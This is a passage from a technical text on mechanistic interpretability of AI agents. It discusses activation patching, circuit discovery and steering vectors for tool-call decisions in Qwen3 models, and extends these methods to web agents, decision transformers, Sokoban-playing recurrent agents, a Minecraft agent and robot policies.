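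Other decisions fit less well. Choosing a chess move is more like the years task, where any later year is correct, because a position may have several good moves. *IBCircuit* (2026), which learns a circuit by training a mask, did better than the older methods on the names task but worse than ACDC on the years task. The paper suggests that the wider range of correct answers makes the circuit harder to learn.

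Another problem is that MIB's graphs have one node for each component, regardless of the position in the prompt where it acts. In the chess network, the important attention weight links different squares in different puzzles, and a graph without squares can't represent that link. Adding squares to the graph would multiply the number of edges.

A single action may also come from several circuits. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored the edges of a 2-billion-parameter model separately for 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each operand. The scores fell into roughly five groups, and problems with the longer number first were in a different group from problems with the longer number second. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. "Turn left" probably covers at least as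 many different situations as "add two numbers", so it makes sense to score edges separately for each kind of maze before averaging the scores.

Researchers have applied ACDC and EAP-IG to a language model's decision to call a tool, but the gradient approximation fails in at least one robot model. It is therefore worth patching a few dozen edges exactly, including some with low estimates, before trusting the rest of the ranking.

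## Worked example: whether a language-model agent calls a tool

A tool-using agent's prompt is harder to change one piece at a time than a chessboard, which has 64 squares in fixed places. The prompt can run to hundreds of tokens and includes role instructions, tool descriptions, rules for formatting a tool call and the user's request. Any of these might affect whether the agent calls a tool or answers in text. Gong and colleagues reduced the difference between two such prompts to a single word.

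### One verb and one token

The experiments mainly used Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 36 layers, and gave it a tool for writing files. A request might begin "Save the function body in solve.py" and continue with a function definition. Its counterpart replaces "Save" with "Explore" and is otherwise identical. The execution verbs were add, build, complete, save and write, and the analysis verbs were discuss, explore, inspect, review and study.

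When this model calls a tool, its reply starts with a token reserved for opening tool calls. The researchers switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which would otherwise come before the call. They could then read the decision from one prediction by checking whether the reserved token was the most probable first token.

They built 500 pairs from programming tasks in Python, Java and C++, used 300 to look for the mechanism and held out 200 for testing. They kept a pair only if the model called the tool after the execution verb and answered in text after the analysis verb. Because of this filter, the decision flips in every pair, which is little evidence of how the model handles coding requests in general.

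The verb's effect also depends on which tool is available. With a file-writing tool, the model called the tool on 100% of requests to write and 4% of requests to review. With a tool for submitting reviews, it called the tool on 34% of requests to write and 100% of requests to review. Swapping the verb seems to isolate whether the request needs the available tool, rather than anything fixed in the meaning of "write" or "review".

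### From the verb to the end of the prompt

The researchers copied the residual stream from the execution run into the analysis run, one layer at a time, at either the verb or the final position of the prompt. The swap restored the tool call when made at the verb in early layers and at the final position in later layers. Replacing the final position's stream as it entered layer 24 restored the call on all the held-out analysis prompts. Twelve of the 36 layers still had to run at that point, so this result is more informative than a swap near the last layer, which would succeed trivially.

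Probing would have suggested a much earlier layer. At the final position, a probe could distinguish execution requests from analysis requests almost from the first layer, but the difference that later controls the call stayed near zero for the first fifteen layers. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) likewise reports that probes on six models, with scores of 0.89 to 0.96 where 0.5 is chance, predict whether a task needs a tool before the model writes anything, though the models can still fail to act on this information.

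The layer-24 swap copies everything that differs between two prompts. To extract what the pairs have in common, Gong and colleagues averaged the differences over the 300 training pairs:

tool-call vector = mean of (execution state − analysis state)

They then added this vector to the layer-24 state on held-out analysis prompts and subtracted it on execution prompts. The call token's average logit was 32.28 on execution prompts and 25.11 on analysis prompts, a gap of 7.17.

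- Adding the vector raised the analysis logit to 32.50. The sufficiency score is the rise divided by the gap, 7.39 / 7.17 = 1.03.
- Subtracting it lowered the execution logit to 24.80. The necessity score is the fall divided by the gap, 7.48 / 7.17 = 1.04.

These scores use the logit of one token, which could rise along with the logits of all competing tokens. The flips are better evidence. Every analysis prompt now produced a call, and no execution prompt did.

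On a separate set of pairs, the researchers fitted a new vector at each neighbouring layer. Adding the layer-22 vector made the agent call the tool on 82.0% of analysis prompts, but the agent still called it on 45.7% of execution prompts after they subtracted the vector. From layer 24 onward, adding the vector always produced a call and subtracting it always prevented one. Adding a random vector of the same length at layer 24 produced calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts, a high rate for a random vector, which suggests that some of these prompts were already close to producing a call.

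*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar direction with a different method. Chen and colleagues ranked ordinary questions by how probable the call token was, then subtracted the average state of the low-ranked questions from that of the high-ranked ones. Adding twice this difference in Qwen3-4B raised the call rate from 7% to 82%, and the method also worked in four other models, including Qwen3-8B. But when they set every prompt to the same high value along the direction, Qwen3-4B called a tool only 16% of the time. They suggest that the decision also depends on what is specific to each question.

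### A tendency to call, and what suppresses it

Gong and colleagues argue that the prompt's format makes calling the tool the default whenever the user presents a task, and that analysis verbs suppress this default. In their account, the verb "write" does not create the signal to call the tool.

They tested this by removing parts of the system prompt and measuring the probability of a tool call. They compared the analysis verbs with five verbs they considered neutral: consider, handle, take, use and process.

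| System prompt | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| Without the tool description | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Without the format rules | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Format rules only | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The format rules make the model tend to call the tool, and the tool description makes it responsive to the wording. Most of this responsiveness comes from the description's content, because replacing the description with neutral text of the same length reduced the gap between the two kinds of verb from 0.845 to 0.576.

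The account is less convincing about the model's default behavior. On a larger set of 300 tasks, the model called the tool on 86.7% of requests with a neutral verb but on 32.3% of requests that gave the bare task with no verb. The neutral verbs "use" and "process" already suggest doing something. Compared with the bare task, execution verbs raise the call rate by more than analysis verbs lower it, so these rates alone are not enough to support the claim of suppression.

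The better evidence comes from inside the network, where most of the difference between execution and analysis prompts builds up in layers 20 to 23. MLPs supply 77.7% of the difference in those layers, and attention heads supply the rest. The researchers broke the MLP outputs into learned features and found that those more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as those more active on execution prompts. Most of the labelled features in the largest analysis group pushed against the tool-call vector, including one that aligns with words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing".

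They then removed the five features that most suppressed tool calls, out of 655,360 in those layers. Calls on analysis prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. Removing randomly chosen suppressing features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. The five features therefore do cause the model to make fewer calls, though about three quarters of the prompts still produced no call after the five were removed.

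Removing them moved the layer-24 state by only 9% of the distance from a typical analysis prompt to a typical execution prompt. Such a small shift changed many decisions, which is consistent with analysis prompts being just below the threshold for a call. In a second experiment that supports this idea, the researchers gave execution prompts the MLP outputs of their analysis counterparts in layers 20 to 23. This moved the state about three quarters of the way towards analysis, but 93.0% of the prompts still produced a call. The opposite swap moved analysis prompts about three quarters of the way towards execution, and 95.0% produced a call. In both cases, resetting only the state's value along the tool-call vector undid the swap's effect on the decision, giving calls on 100% of execution prompts and none of the analysis prompts. Those MLPs therefore affect the decision largely through this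 one direction.

### The 18-component core and its random rivals

A small group of components might still be mostly responsible for producing and reading the vector. To look for one, Gong and colleagues ran ACDC, which deletes connections one at a time, on four sizes of Qwen3. They copied the surviving components' outputs from the execution run into the analysis run and measured normalised recovery, then repeated this with random sets of components of the same size. Finally, they replaced the surviving components' outputs in the execution run with those from the analysis run and measured the share of the score lost.

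| Model | Components in core | Recovery, core | Recovery, random sets | Score lost without core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | 0.989 | 0.881 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18 | 0.998 | 0.871 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.41 |

A core of 18 components reaches a recovery of 1.00, but in Qwen3-8B random sets of 18 average 0.977, so the perfect score is almost no evidence that these particular components form a circuit. The removal test is more informative. Without its core, the 8-billion-parameter model keeps about 40% of the score and the 14-billion-parameter model about 59%. But the random comparison covers only the recovery test, so it's unclear how much removing any other 18 components would lower the score.

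Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the random baseline into a statistical test by drawing 100 random circuits and checking whether the proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of them. The random circuits can be the same size as the proposed one, which makes the test easy to pass, or much larger. The hand-built circuits for the names and years tasks in GPT-2 small beat even random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. The average for random sets in the table above doesn't show how often one of them matches the core.

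Size-matched random sets can also fail badly. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models continue "The bridge was inspected by the", which should be followed by a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should be followed by a thing. In Qwen3-4B, a circuit with 1.74% of the edges reached 85% faithfulness, and random sets of the same size scored about 86 percentage points lower. Beating a random set is still an easy test. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that when the same search method produces two circuits of equal size, the one with higher faithfulness can behave worse on new inputs.

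Gong and colleagues also used EAP-IG, which ranks connections by gradient estimates, on 100 pairs in Qwen3-8B.

| Connections kept | Components they touch | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 229 | −0.01 |
| 10,000 | 553 | 0.28 |
| 20,000 | 708 | 0.45 |
| 50,000 | 937 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 1,075 | 0.81 |

The smallest of these graphs contains all 18 core components but recovers nothing, probably because the two tests treat the rest of the network differently. The core test overwrites the core's outputs and lets other components respond. The EAP-IG test keeps only the chosen connections active and holds the others at their analysis values. If the model is already close to calling the tool on analysis prompts, overwriting the outputs of almost any set of components may be enough for the rest of the network to complete the change. The core's perfect score would then depend on hundreds of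 components outside it.

### How a small state controls a widely spread computation

Suppose an invented model has 200 components that each add 0.05 to one direction of the residual stream after "write" and nothing after "discuss". The total is 10 after "write" and 0 after "discuss", and the later layers call the tool if it exceeds 5. Copying the total from one run to the other always flips the decision, because the decision depends only on that number. But no small circuit produces the total, so copying the outputs of 18 components changes it by only 0.9, which is too little to flip the decision.

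The tool-call vector seems to be a total of this kind. Someone can control the decision by setting it, without knowing which components contributed to it or how they detected the verb. Gong and colleagues say the detailed computation from the prompt to the vector remains unresolved.

Several components also read the vector out. Three attention heads in layers 29 and 33 attend more to the format rules on execution prompts and write towards the call token. Adding the vector on analysis prompts brings their contributions close to execution levels. For head 9 in layer 29, the contribution rises from 1.43 to 6.91, compared with 6.99 on execution prompts. But a large direct contribution doesn't imply a large effect. The direct contribution of head 29 in layer 33 differs by 7.91 between the two kinds of prompt, but patching that head turned only 4.9% of analysis replies into calls. For head 6 in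 layer 25 the difference is 0.06, yet patching it turned 36.9% into calls, presumably because later components respond to its output.

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for the choice of *which* tool to call. They averaged a model's states over a few requests for each tool and used the difference between two averages to push the model from one tool to the other. Across eight models, this produced a call to the intended tool for 56–78% of tool pairs. When they instead patched the full difference between two requests, the part along the direction between the averages accounted for 30–84% of the effect, so other dimensions mattered too. They also patched individual heads and MLPs, and describe the important ones as carrying the preference without forming a complete circuit.

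Wu and colleagues checked late interventions by comparing their direction with one that only raises the score of the tool's name. Near the last layer, the second direction worked at least as well, so a successful intervention there provides little evidence about the model's choice of tool. In the middle layers, their direction switched more calls, and it kept 92–100% of its effect after they removed the part that raises the names' scores.

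### Beyond the coding prompts

Gong and colleagues tested the coding vector on web searches, database queries and e-mails, with new tools and new verbs. After they adjusted its length for each setting, the vector flipped the decision in both directions for all 100 pairs in each setting. On requests they wrote with no instruction verb, such as questions or remarks about something the user hadn't yet done, subtracting the unadjusted vector stopped 93.1% of the 160 calls they tested.

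The hardest test used τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The prompts contained earlier turns, past tool calls and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the coding vector suppressed 36.7% of Qwen3-8B's calls, and adding it converted 70.0% of text turns into calls. Random vectors of the same length changed 1.5% and 0.0%, respectively. The vector still works on real agent transcripts, but it no longer controls every decision.

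The researchers repeated the whole procedure on six other models, fitting a separate vector to each. The last two columns below give the results on τ²-Bench.

| Model | Layers run before the swap | Calls restored by swapping the full state | Calls suppressed | Text turns turned into calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 36 | 100% | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | 100% | 36.7% | 70.0% |
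| Qwen3-14B | 34 of 40 | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31 of 32 | 99.0% | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31 of 32 | 100% | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 25 of 40 | 100% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 35 of 40 | 93.5% | 95.5% | 45.0% |

The near-perfect swaps are not equally impressive. In both Qwen3.5 models only one layer remained after the swap, so it could hardly have failed.

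Producing calls is also a harder test than suppressing them, because many kinds of damage can stop a model from writing a particular token. Random vectors suppressed up to 17.3% of calls in these conversations and produced none. A random vector at 1.5 times the normal strength suppressed 73.8% of Qwen3.5-9B's calls on the requests without a verb. The 7.5% for Qwen3.5-4B is therefore a real weakness, especially as its vector came from the same kind of telecom conversation. In all seven models, features more active on analysis prompts contributed 1.3 to 3.3 times as much as those more active on execution prompts. The suppression account has broader support than any particular layer or component.

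### When there is no single word to change

In many agent failures, the input has no word like the request verb that can be swapped to make a counterfactual pair. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied web agents that try to use page elements that don't exist, in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites and gave it a list of the available actions at each step. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the agent tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have.

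They had no matched pairs, so they corrupted parts of the prompt with random noise in cases where the agent had invented a "Search" element. The probability of "Search" was 0.67 after noise on the task description and 0.33 after noise on the action list. Restoring clean activations then recovered up to 0.36 for the action list and less than 0.02 for the task description. The experiment shows that the action list matters, but it doesn't locate the computation, because the 0.36 came from the last of 28 layers.

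Adding noise to the list doesn't show which property of the list matters. The cause might be a missing search box, a misleading label or the list's length, and noise hides all of these at once. Replacing "save" with "explore" changes one known thing, so the effect of a successful swap can be attributed to that change. The relevant input also varied from step to step. In half of the steps with valid actions, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its action history when noise hid the list.

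The search for responsible components did little better. The best of many combined adjustments to attention heads and MLPs corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Adding a single direction taken from a probe corrected 85% and spoiled 7%. As with tool calls, a single direction controlled behaviour that no small set of components explained. But this direction depended partly on the prompt's layout, and it corrected only 58% when the researchers changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list.

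Aghzal and colleagues also tried to build counterfactual pairs by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen and rerunning the agent. It invented an element in only 38% of cases. This doesn't necessarily rule out patching, since the tool-call study also discarded pairs that didn't flip. The larger obstacle is that the original and altered runs diverged after the first action. One step later, they chose the same action only 28% of the time and were often on different pages, so their activations no longer had clear counterparts to swap.

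## Agents that act over many steps: histories, target returns and recurrent memory

The web agent's paired runs diverged after a single action. Most agents take many actions, and their choices often depend on what they saw or did earlier.

Suppose a maze agent sees the cheese at step 3, walks along a corridor where the cheese is out of sight, and reaches a junction at step 8. To build a counterfactual pair, a researcher could move the cheese in the step 3 observation and leave steps 4 to 8 unchanged. This changes only one thing, but it may create an impossible history, because an agent that saw the cheese somewhere else might have walked down another corridor. The researcher could instead move the cheese and rerun the episode from step 3. The new history is possible, but by step 8 the agent's position, view and past actions may all be different, and patching activations between the two runs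 would transfer those differences along with the cheese's location. Editing only the step 3 observation gives a possible history only if the agent would still have taken the same actions and had the same later observations up to the junction.

The agent may also store the same fact in several places. By step 8, the activations from steps 4 to 7 may hold copies of the cheese's location, which a swap at step 3 alone would leave in place. Something similar may happen in language-model agents that write out their reasoning before they act. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers swapped activations at up to the last 12 tokens of the reasoning. Swapping the whole window redirected 20.8% of pairs to the donor's action at the best layer, while swapping a low-dimensional part of it redirected none. Changing the reasoning text itself had strong effects. The text before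 the window still came from the recipient, so the network could have recovered the original choice from it, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Finally, an altered action changes every later input. If the patched agent turns right instead of left, it sees a different corridor at the next step. The researcher therefore has to decide whether to let the agent take the altered action.

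### One decision or a whole episode

In a single-decision test, the researcher feeds the agent a fixed history, patches some activations and reads the logits for the next action, which the agent never takes. This measures how much the patched activations contribute to one choice, and the result is the same every time. In a played-out test, the agent acts on its patched logits, the environment responds, and the episode continues. This measures how the patch affects the agent's behaviour, including any later mistakes and recoveries.

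The two tests can disagree. A patch may flip the agent's choice at a junction, but the agent may then turn back at the dead end and still reach the cheese, a few steps late. Conversely, a patch that adds a 2% chance of an irreversible mistake at each step looks harmless in any single decision, but over 50 steps the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Askari and colleagues tested effects on both the next choice and the longer route in LEHD, a routing solver that receives its starting point, its current stop and the unvisited stops at every step. They replaced the representation of the current stop or the starting point with an average and measured the drop in the probability of the next stop. The current stop mattered strongly for this choice. They also swapped the starting point for an already visited stop and let the solver continue, in one example for 22 steps.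 Some replacement stops differed from the starting point mainly in direction and others mainly in distance, to separate the effects of the two. They conclude that the starting point guides the broader route, an influence that a test of the next choice alone could easily understate.

A played-out test also needs a rule for how long to patch. Patching at one step shows whether the change lasts, while patching at every step shows how far a sustained change can steer the agent. Random events add another complication, because two runs may differ even without a patch. A fair comparison can go like this:

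1. Start both runs from the same saved state of the environment, including its random number generator.
2. Have the agent take its most probable action each time. If it normally samples its actions, give both runs the same random number at each step, from a generator separate from the environment's.
3. Check the set-up by patching in the run's own activations. Every action should match the unpatched run.
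4. Repeat with many seeds and compare the averages.

Sharing random numbers between the runs greatly reduces differences unrelated to the patch. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of turning left from 0.60 to 0.55, with right as the only alternative. If each run turns left whenever the shared random number is below its probability, their actions differ only when the number falls between 0.55 and 0.60, which is 5% of the time. With independent random numbers, they would differ 49% of the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to the patch. Once the agent has taken a different action, the same random event may affect it differently, so shared seeds can't keep the runs matched forever and the fourth step is necessary.

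### Decision transformers and target returns

Some agents take their history as a sequence of tokens, which makes it easy to see where each fact enters. A decision transformer learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Each step of the episode supplies three tokens: a return-to-go, an observation (often called the state) and an action. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, write the input at step *t*, for a memory of *k* steps, as

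(*R*ₜ₋ₖ₊₁, *o*ₜ₋ₖ₊₁, *a*ₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, *R*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *R*ₜ, *o*ₜ),

and the network outputs the action *a*ₜ. The return-to-go *R*ₜ is the sum of all rewards from step *t* to the end of the episode. If an agent receives rewards of 0, 2 and 1, its returns-to-go are 3, 3 and 1.

These sums are available during training because the episodes are already over. When the agent acts, its user chooses a target for the first step and then subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. A high target makes the network imitate successful episodes, and a low one makes it imitate failures. Researchers can change the target without altering anything in the world, which makes it convenient for building counterfactual pairs.

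Bloom (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, tried activation patching on a small decision transformer called MemoryDT. It has three layers of eight heads and a memory of nine steps. Each step takes three tokens, except the current one, which has no action yet, so the input is 26 tokens long. In its task, the agent starts in a gridworld corridor beside an instruction object, either a key or a ball, and walks to the far end, where a key and a ball lie on opposite sides. It earns a reward for going to the object that matches the instruction.

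With a target return of 0.90, MemoryDT usually walks to the end and turns towards the matching object, while with a target of 0 it turns towards the other one. Turning left or right is the only meaningful decision, like the choice at a decision square in the maze.

This task avoids the problem of impossible histories. The instruction is visible only in the first observation, and the walk down the corridor is the same whichever object it shows. Bloom could therefore change the key to a ball in that observation without changing the rest of the history. In the position he chose, this moved the logit difference, left minus right, from −0.066 to −8.275. In the activation swaps, the instruction's effect passed directly from the first observation to the observation at the deciding step, four steps later, from which the network predicts its action. The steps in between did not seem to relay it.

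In the clean run, however, the logit difference of −0.066 makes left and right nearly equally probable, while −8.275 makes right about 3,900 times as probable as left. Both values favour right, so the input pair doesn't flip the agent's choice. A recovery of 1 means only that a swap has removed the strong preference for right, and doesn't show what would make the agent turn left.

A right turn in this position may also begin either a move towards the ball or a look back at the instruction, and the logit difference doesn't show which. The key is on the left and the ball is on the right. When the instruction is a key and the target return is high, MemoryDT turns right twice to look back at the instruction, then turns right again and collects the reward, if it always takes its most probable action.

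Bloom then kept the instruction fixed and changed the target return at every step, which moved the logit difference from −0.066 to −5.096. Swapping the output of the middle layer's MLP recovered 0.87 of the gap, but swapping that of the last layer's MLP recovered nothing. These two scores are compatible, although Bloom found them strange and wondered whether he had made a mistake. The middle MLP's output could bypass the last MLP and reach the action logits either directly through the residual stream or through the last layer's attention heads. Path patching could separate these routes.

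The post's labels also seem inconsistent. It gives the clean run a target of 0 and the corrupted run a target of 0.90. Elsewhere, it reports that MemoryDT has no clear preference in this position when the target is about 0.90, and turns right 88% of the time when the target is 0. The logit differences fit that description only if the labels are reversed. The first experiment also suggests a reversal, because the post calls a strong preference for right after a ball instruction a failure, although it is a success when the ball is on the right. The labels don't affect the size of the effects, but they do affect any account of how the network uses the target. Bloom presents these maps as curiosities and doesn't claim to have found a complete circuit.

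### Why swapping one return token fails

Bloom had to change the target at every step. The reward in this task comes only at the end, so the return-to-go stays constant throughout the episode and MemoryDT receives the same number nine times. If the network can read the target from any copy, noising one copy has no effect, just as noising one of several interchangeable heads has no effect. Denoising one copy gives the network two different targets at once, which never happened in training.

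A researcher can swap the activations of all the return tokens together at each layer, and separately swap those of the observation token at the deciding step. If the first swap stops changing the action at the layer where the second starts to, information about the target has probably moved from the return tokens to the observation token, where the network chooses its action. Swapping smaller groups of return tokens would then show whether some copies of the target matter more than others. Attention patterns can suggest which copies to test. When Bloom set the target to 0, the later return and action tokens attended strongly to the return token at the seventh step, but attention alone doesn't show that this copy affects the action.

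In theory, the older copies are unnecessary. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is the reward received in between, so the returns 3, 3 and 1 in the example above mean that the first two rewards were 0 and 2. Wang, Liu and colleagues show that under the standard assumptions for a partly visible environment, past rewards add nothing useful for choosing an action once the agent has its past observations and actions. Only the latest return-to-go then matters. This result doesn't apply if rewards contain information that the observations and actions don't. Even where it applies, older returns may help a network learn, for example by distinguishing states that look alike but lead to very different rewards.

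The argument concerns what an agent needs, but a trained network may use more than that. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained decision transformers on two simulated movement tasks where the latest state is enough to choose an action, and the models still spread their attention widely over the history. The researchers also tested a version that could use only the latest return. Its scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points across nine datasets, so the older returns contributed little to performance. Their redesign removes the return tokens from the transformer and applies the latest return just before the action output, so a patching study of that model would have only one return value to swap. On an ordinary decision transformer, the researcher still has to test whether swapping the latest return token is enough.

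### Plans inside a recurrent agent

A recurrent agent carries a memory from step to step and updates it, instead of rereading its past observations. A change at one step can therefore affect every later one. The best-studied examples play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agents in these studies use an architecture called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It has three layers, each with a memory arranged as a grid that matches the board. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. To patch it, a researcher must therefore choose a layer, a square, a step and a tick.

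Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the memory after the third tick. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes could also predict "never". The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long route. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route. They also added a vector for movement along the long route, until the agent or the box had started along it.

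In this test over full episodes, the agent walked the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of levels and pushed a box along it in 56.2% to 80.6%, depending on the layer. For walking, random directions of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time on average, but the standard deviations were more than 30 percentage points, so some of them worked quite often. The contrast was clearest for boxes in the third layer, where the success rate was 80.6%, compared with 4.1% for random directions. The experiment shows that the represented plan can steer a whole episode, but because the edits continued throughout, it doesn't show how long the effect of a single edit would last.

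The effect of an edit often doesn't last. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also edited the memory along probe directions, but used harder, standard levels and measured whether individual moves changed as intended. In one nearly empty level, they imposed a roundabout route for the first four steps. The agent followed it, then switched to a shorter route as soon as the edits stopped. In another level with two equally good routes, a single edit at the first step made the agent commit to one of them. Without the edit, it took three steps to the right, came back and went left.

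The researchers suggest that their edits sometimes failed because they changed only the square that the box or agent occupied, while other squares still held the old plan. Repeated return tokens cause the same problem, except that the copies are spread over time instead of over the board. A probe's accuracy was also a poor predictor of how well edits based on it worked. The probe for the agent's directions had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 72.3%, yet editing along it changed only 7.1% of moves as intended. For box directions, the figures were 86.4% and 49.3%.

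Early in a level, the same agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, apparently to get more time to compute its plan. When the researchers made it stand still and keep computing for the same number of steps instead, it followed the same path afterward for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. A patch that removes a circle could therefore change several actions and the timing of all later ones while leaving the plan intact. Comparing played-out runs by box pushes would be more informative than comparing them step by step.

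Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan from individual channels of the memory without a probe. For example, one channel is active at squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. They edited these channels in 10,000 recorded moves and counted how often the agent switched to a chosen alternative action. The last two rows give the corresponding best-case figures for the earlier probes.

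| Edited activations | Moves changed |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, along a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, along a probe | 20.7% |

The first two rows are the least surprising because their channels hold the next action just before the output stage uses it. Editing them resembles swapping activations near the last layer of a transformer. The box-movement channels are more informative because they also represent pushes many steps ahead. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that pushed one, which probably lowered their score.

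To test whether the channels serve as memory, the researchers erased what selected channels had carried over from earlier steps but let the network recompute them from its input. Doing this to all 59 channels that represent paths reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels reduced the number by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. So the plan depends on information kept from one step to the next.

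Each layer's memory has two parts, a cell state and a hidden state. Replacing the cell state with its average at the first tick of every step lowered performance by about 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level. A patch that copied only the cell state from a donor could therefore miss most of the information in this agent's memory.

The effect of an edit also depends on when it is made. In a level with two equally short routes for a box, both plans were active during the first step, and one had suppressed the other by the end of the second. An edit made before that point can change which plan is chosen, while a later one has to reverse the choice. In another level, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished plans into the starting memory, for routes of 13 and 7 moves. When both plans were two squares short of the target, the agent took the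 longer route. When the longer plan was three squares short and the shorter plan was two squares short, it took the shorter route. This suggests that the network favours the plan that is quickest to complete, which is usually, but not always, the one for the shortest route.

Unlike the MemoryDT experiments, none of these Sokoban interventions copied activations between a matched pair of runs. Bush and colleagues and the 2024 study made edits along probe directions. The 2025 study edited channels, erased them or wrote in plans by hand. Like the hand edits to the maze agent, these edits may create values that the network never produces on its own. A paired experiment could use two levels that differ only by one wall, which blocks the short route. Copying the memory at selected squares from one run to the other, tick by tick, would show whether naturally occurring values carry the plan. Both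 runs should start with an empty memory, and the copying should happen before their first moves differ.

### When the situation won't repeat

Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things in a three-dimensional world, is much harder to control than Sokoban, where it is easy to copy a level and change one wall. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos et al., 2024) studies VPT, a 250-million-parameter agent that plays Minecraft from the screen image. Each episode takes place in a newly generated world. VPT chooses 20 actions a second and remembers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, but its task of making a diamond pickaxe takes 3 to 10 minutes when it succeeds.

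Researchers found that VPT sometimes mistakes a villager in brown clothes for a tree trunk if the villager stands under leaves. Villagers run away when attacked, so the researchers had to hold one in place with four invisible blocks. A matched pair would need a real trunk in the same spot, with the same light, leaves and preceding frames.

VPT's behaviour also varies in identical situations, because it samples its actions. The researchers placed it in front of two villagers, one on each side at equal distances. In about 100 runs, it went left about half the time and right about half the time, apart from several runs in which it ignored both villagers and one in which it turned round and walked away. They also once saw VPT pick up the logs it needed for crafting, drop them and go off to find more trees. They needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again.

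Testing every component by playing out episodes is impractical. One episode takes about 15 minutes of processor time, and VPT's attention heads have 8,192 separate outputs, so running 100 episodes for each output would take about 23 years on one processor.

Instead, Jucys and colleagues recorded 300 frames of one episode and replayed them. VPT gives the same action probabilities whenever it sees the same frames, so the single-decision test is exactly repeatable. At each frame, they set the 8,192 outputs to zero one at a time and recorded the change in the probability of attacking. They ablated outputs rather than swapping them, but the same recording would work for patching. The ablations had a noticeable effect only when VPT was uncertain. When the probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%, no single ablation made a difference in either probability or log probability. For VPT, as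 for the maze agent, patching is useful only at the few moments when the agent is undecided.

Replaying frames keeps the history fixed, but an edit to that history can have effects that last longer than the memory's length suggests. When the researchers inserted a single frame of the inventory screen, VPT's action probabilities still differed by about 0.1% after that frame had left the 128-frame window, presumably because later frames had passed on some of its influence. A patch at one frame can spread in the same way, so an experimenter should restore the original memory before testing the next frame.

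An intervention may have a large effect on a replayed decision without changing how well the agent performs the task. In earlier work that Jucys and colleagues discuss, Joseph and colleagues averaged out VPT's attention heads one at a time. Removing one head significantly changed the logits for attacking, but VPT completed its tasks as well as before.

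## Worked example: which object a robot reaches for

At the start of an episode, an agent has no history for a counterfactual edit to contradict. With a robot arm, a researcher can keep the arm's pose fixed while swapping two objects on the table or changing one noun in the instruction, then compare the resulting movements. Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, used such pairs to trace how a model turns a camera image and an instruction into a reach towards one object.

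### From a sentence to a movement

The policies in this example are vision-language-action models, which have two main parts. The backbone is a transformer that reads camera images and text together. A smaller transformer, the action expert, reads activations from the backbone and outputs movements. In π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, the action expert produces 50 actions at a time. Each action is seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing it.

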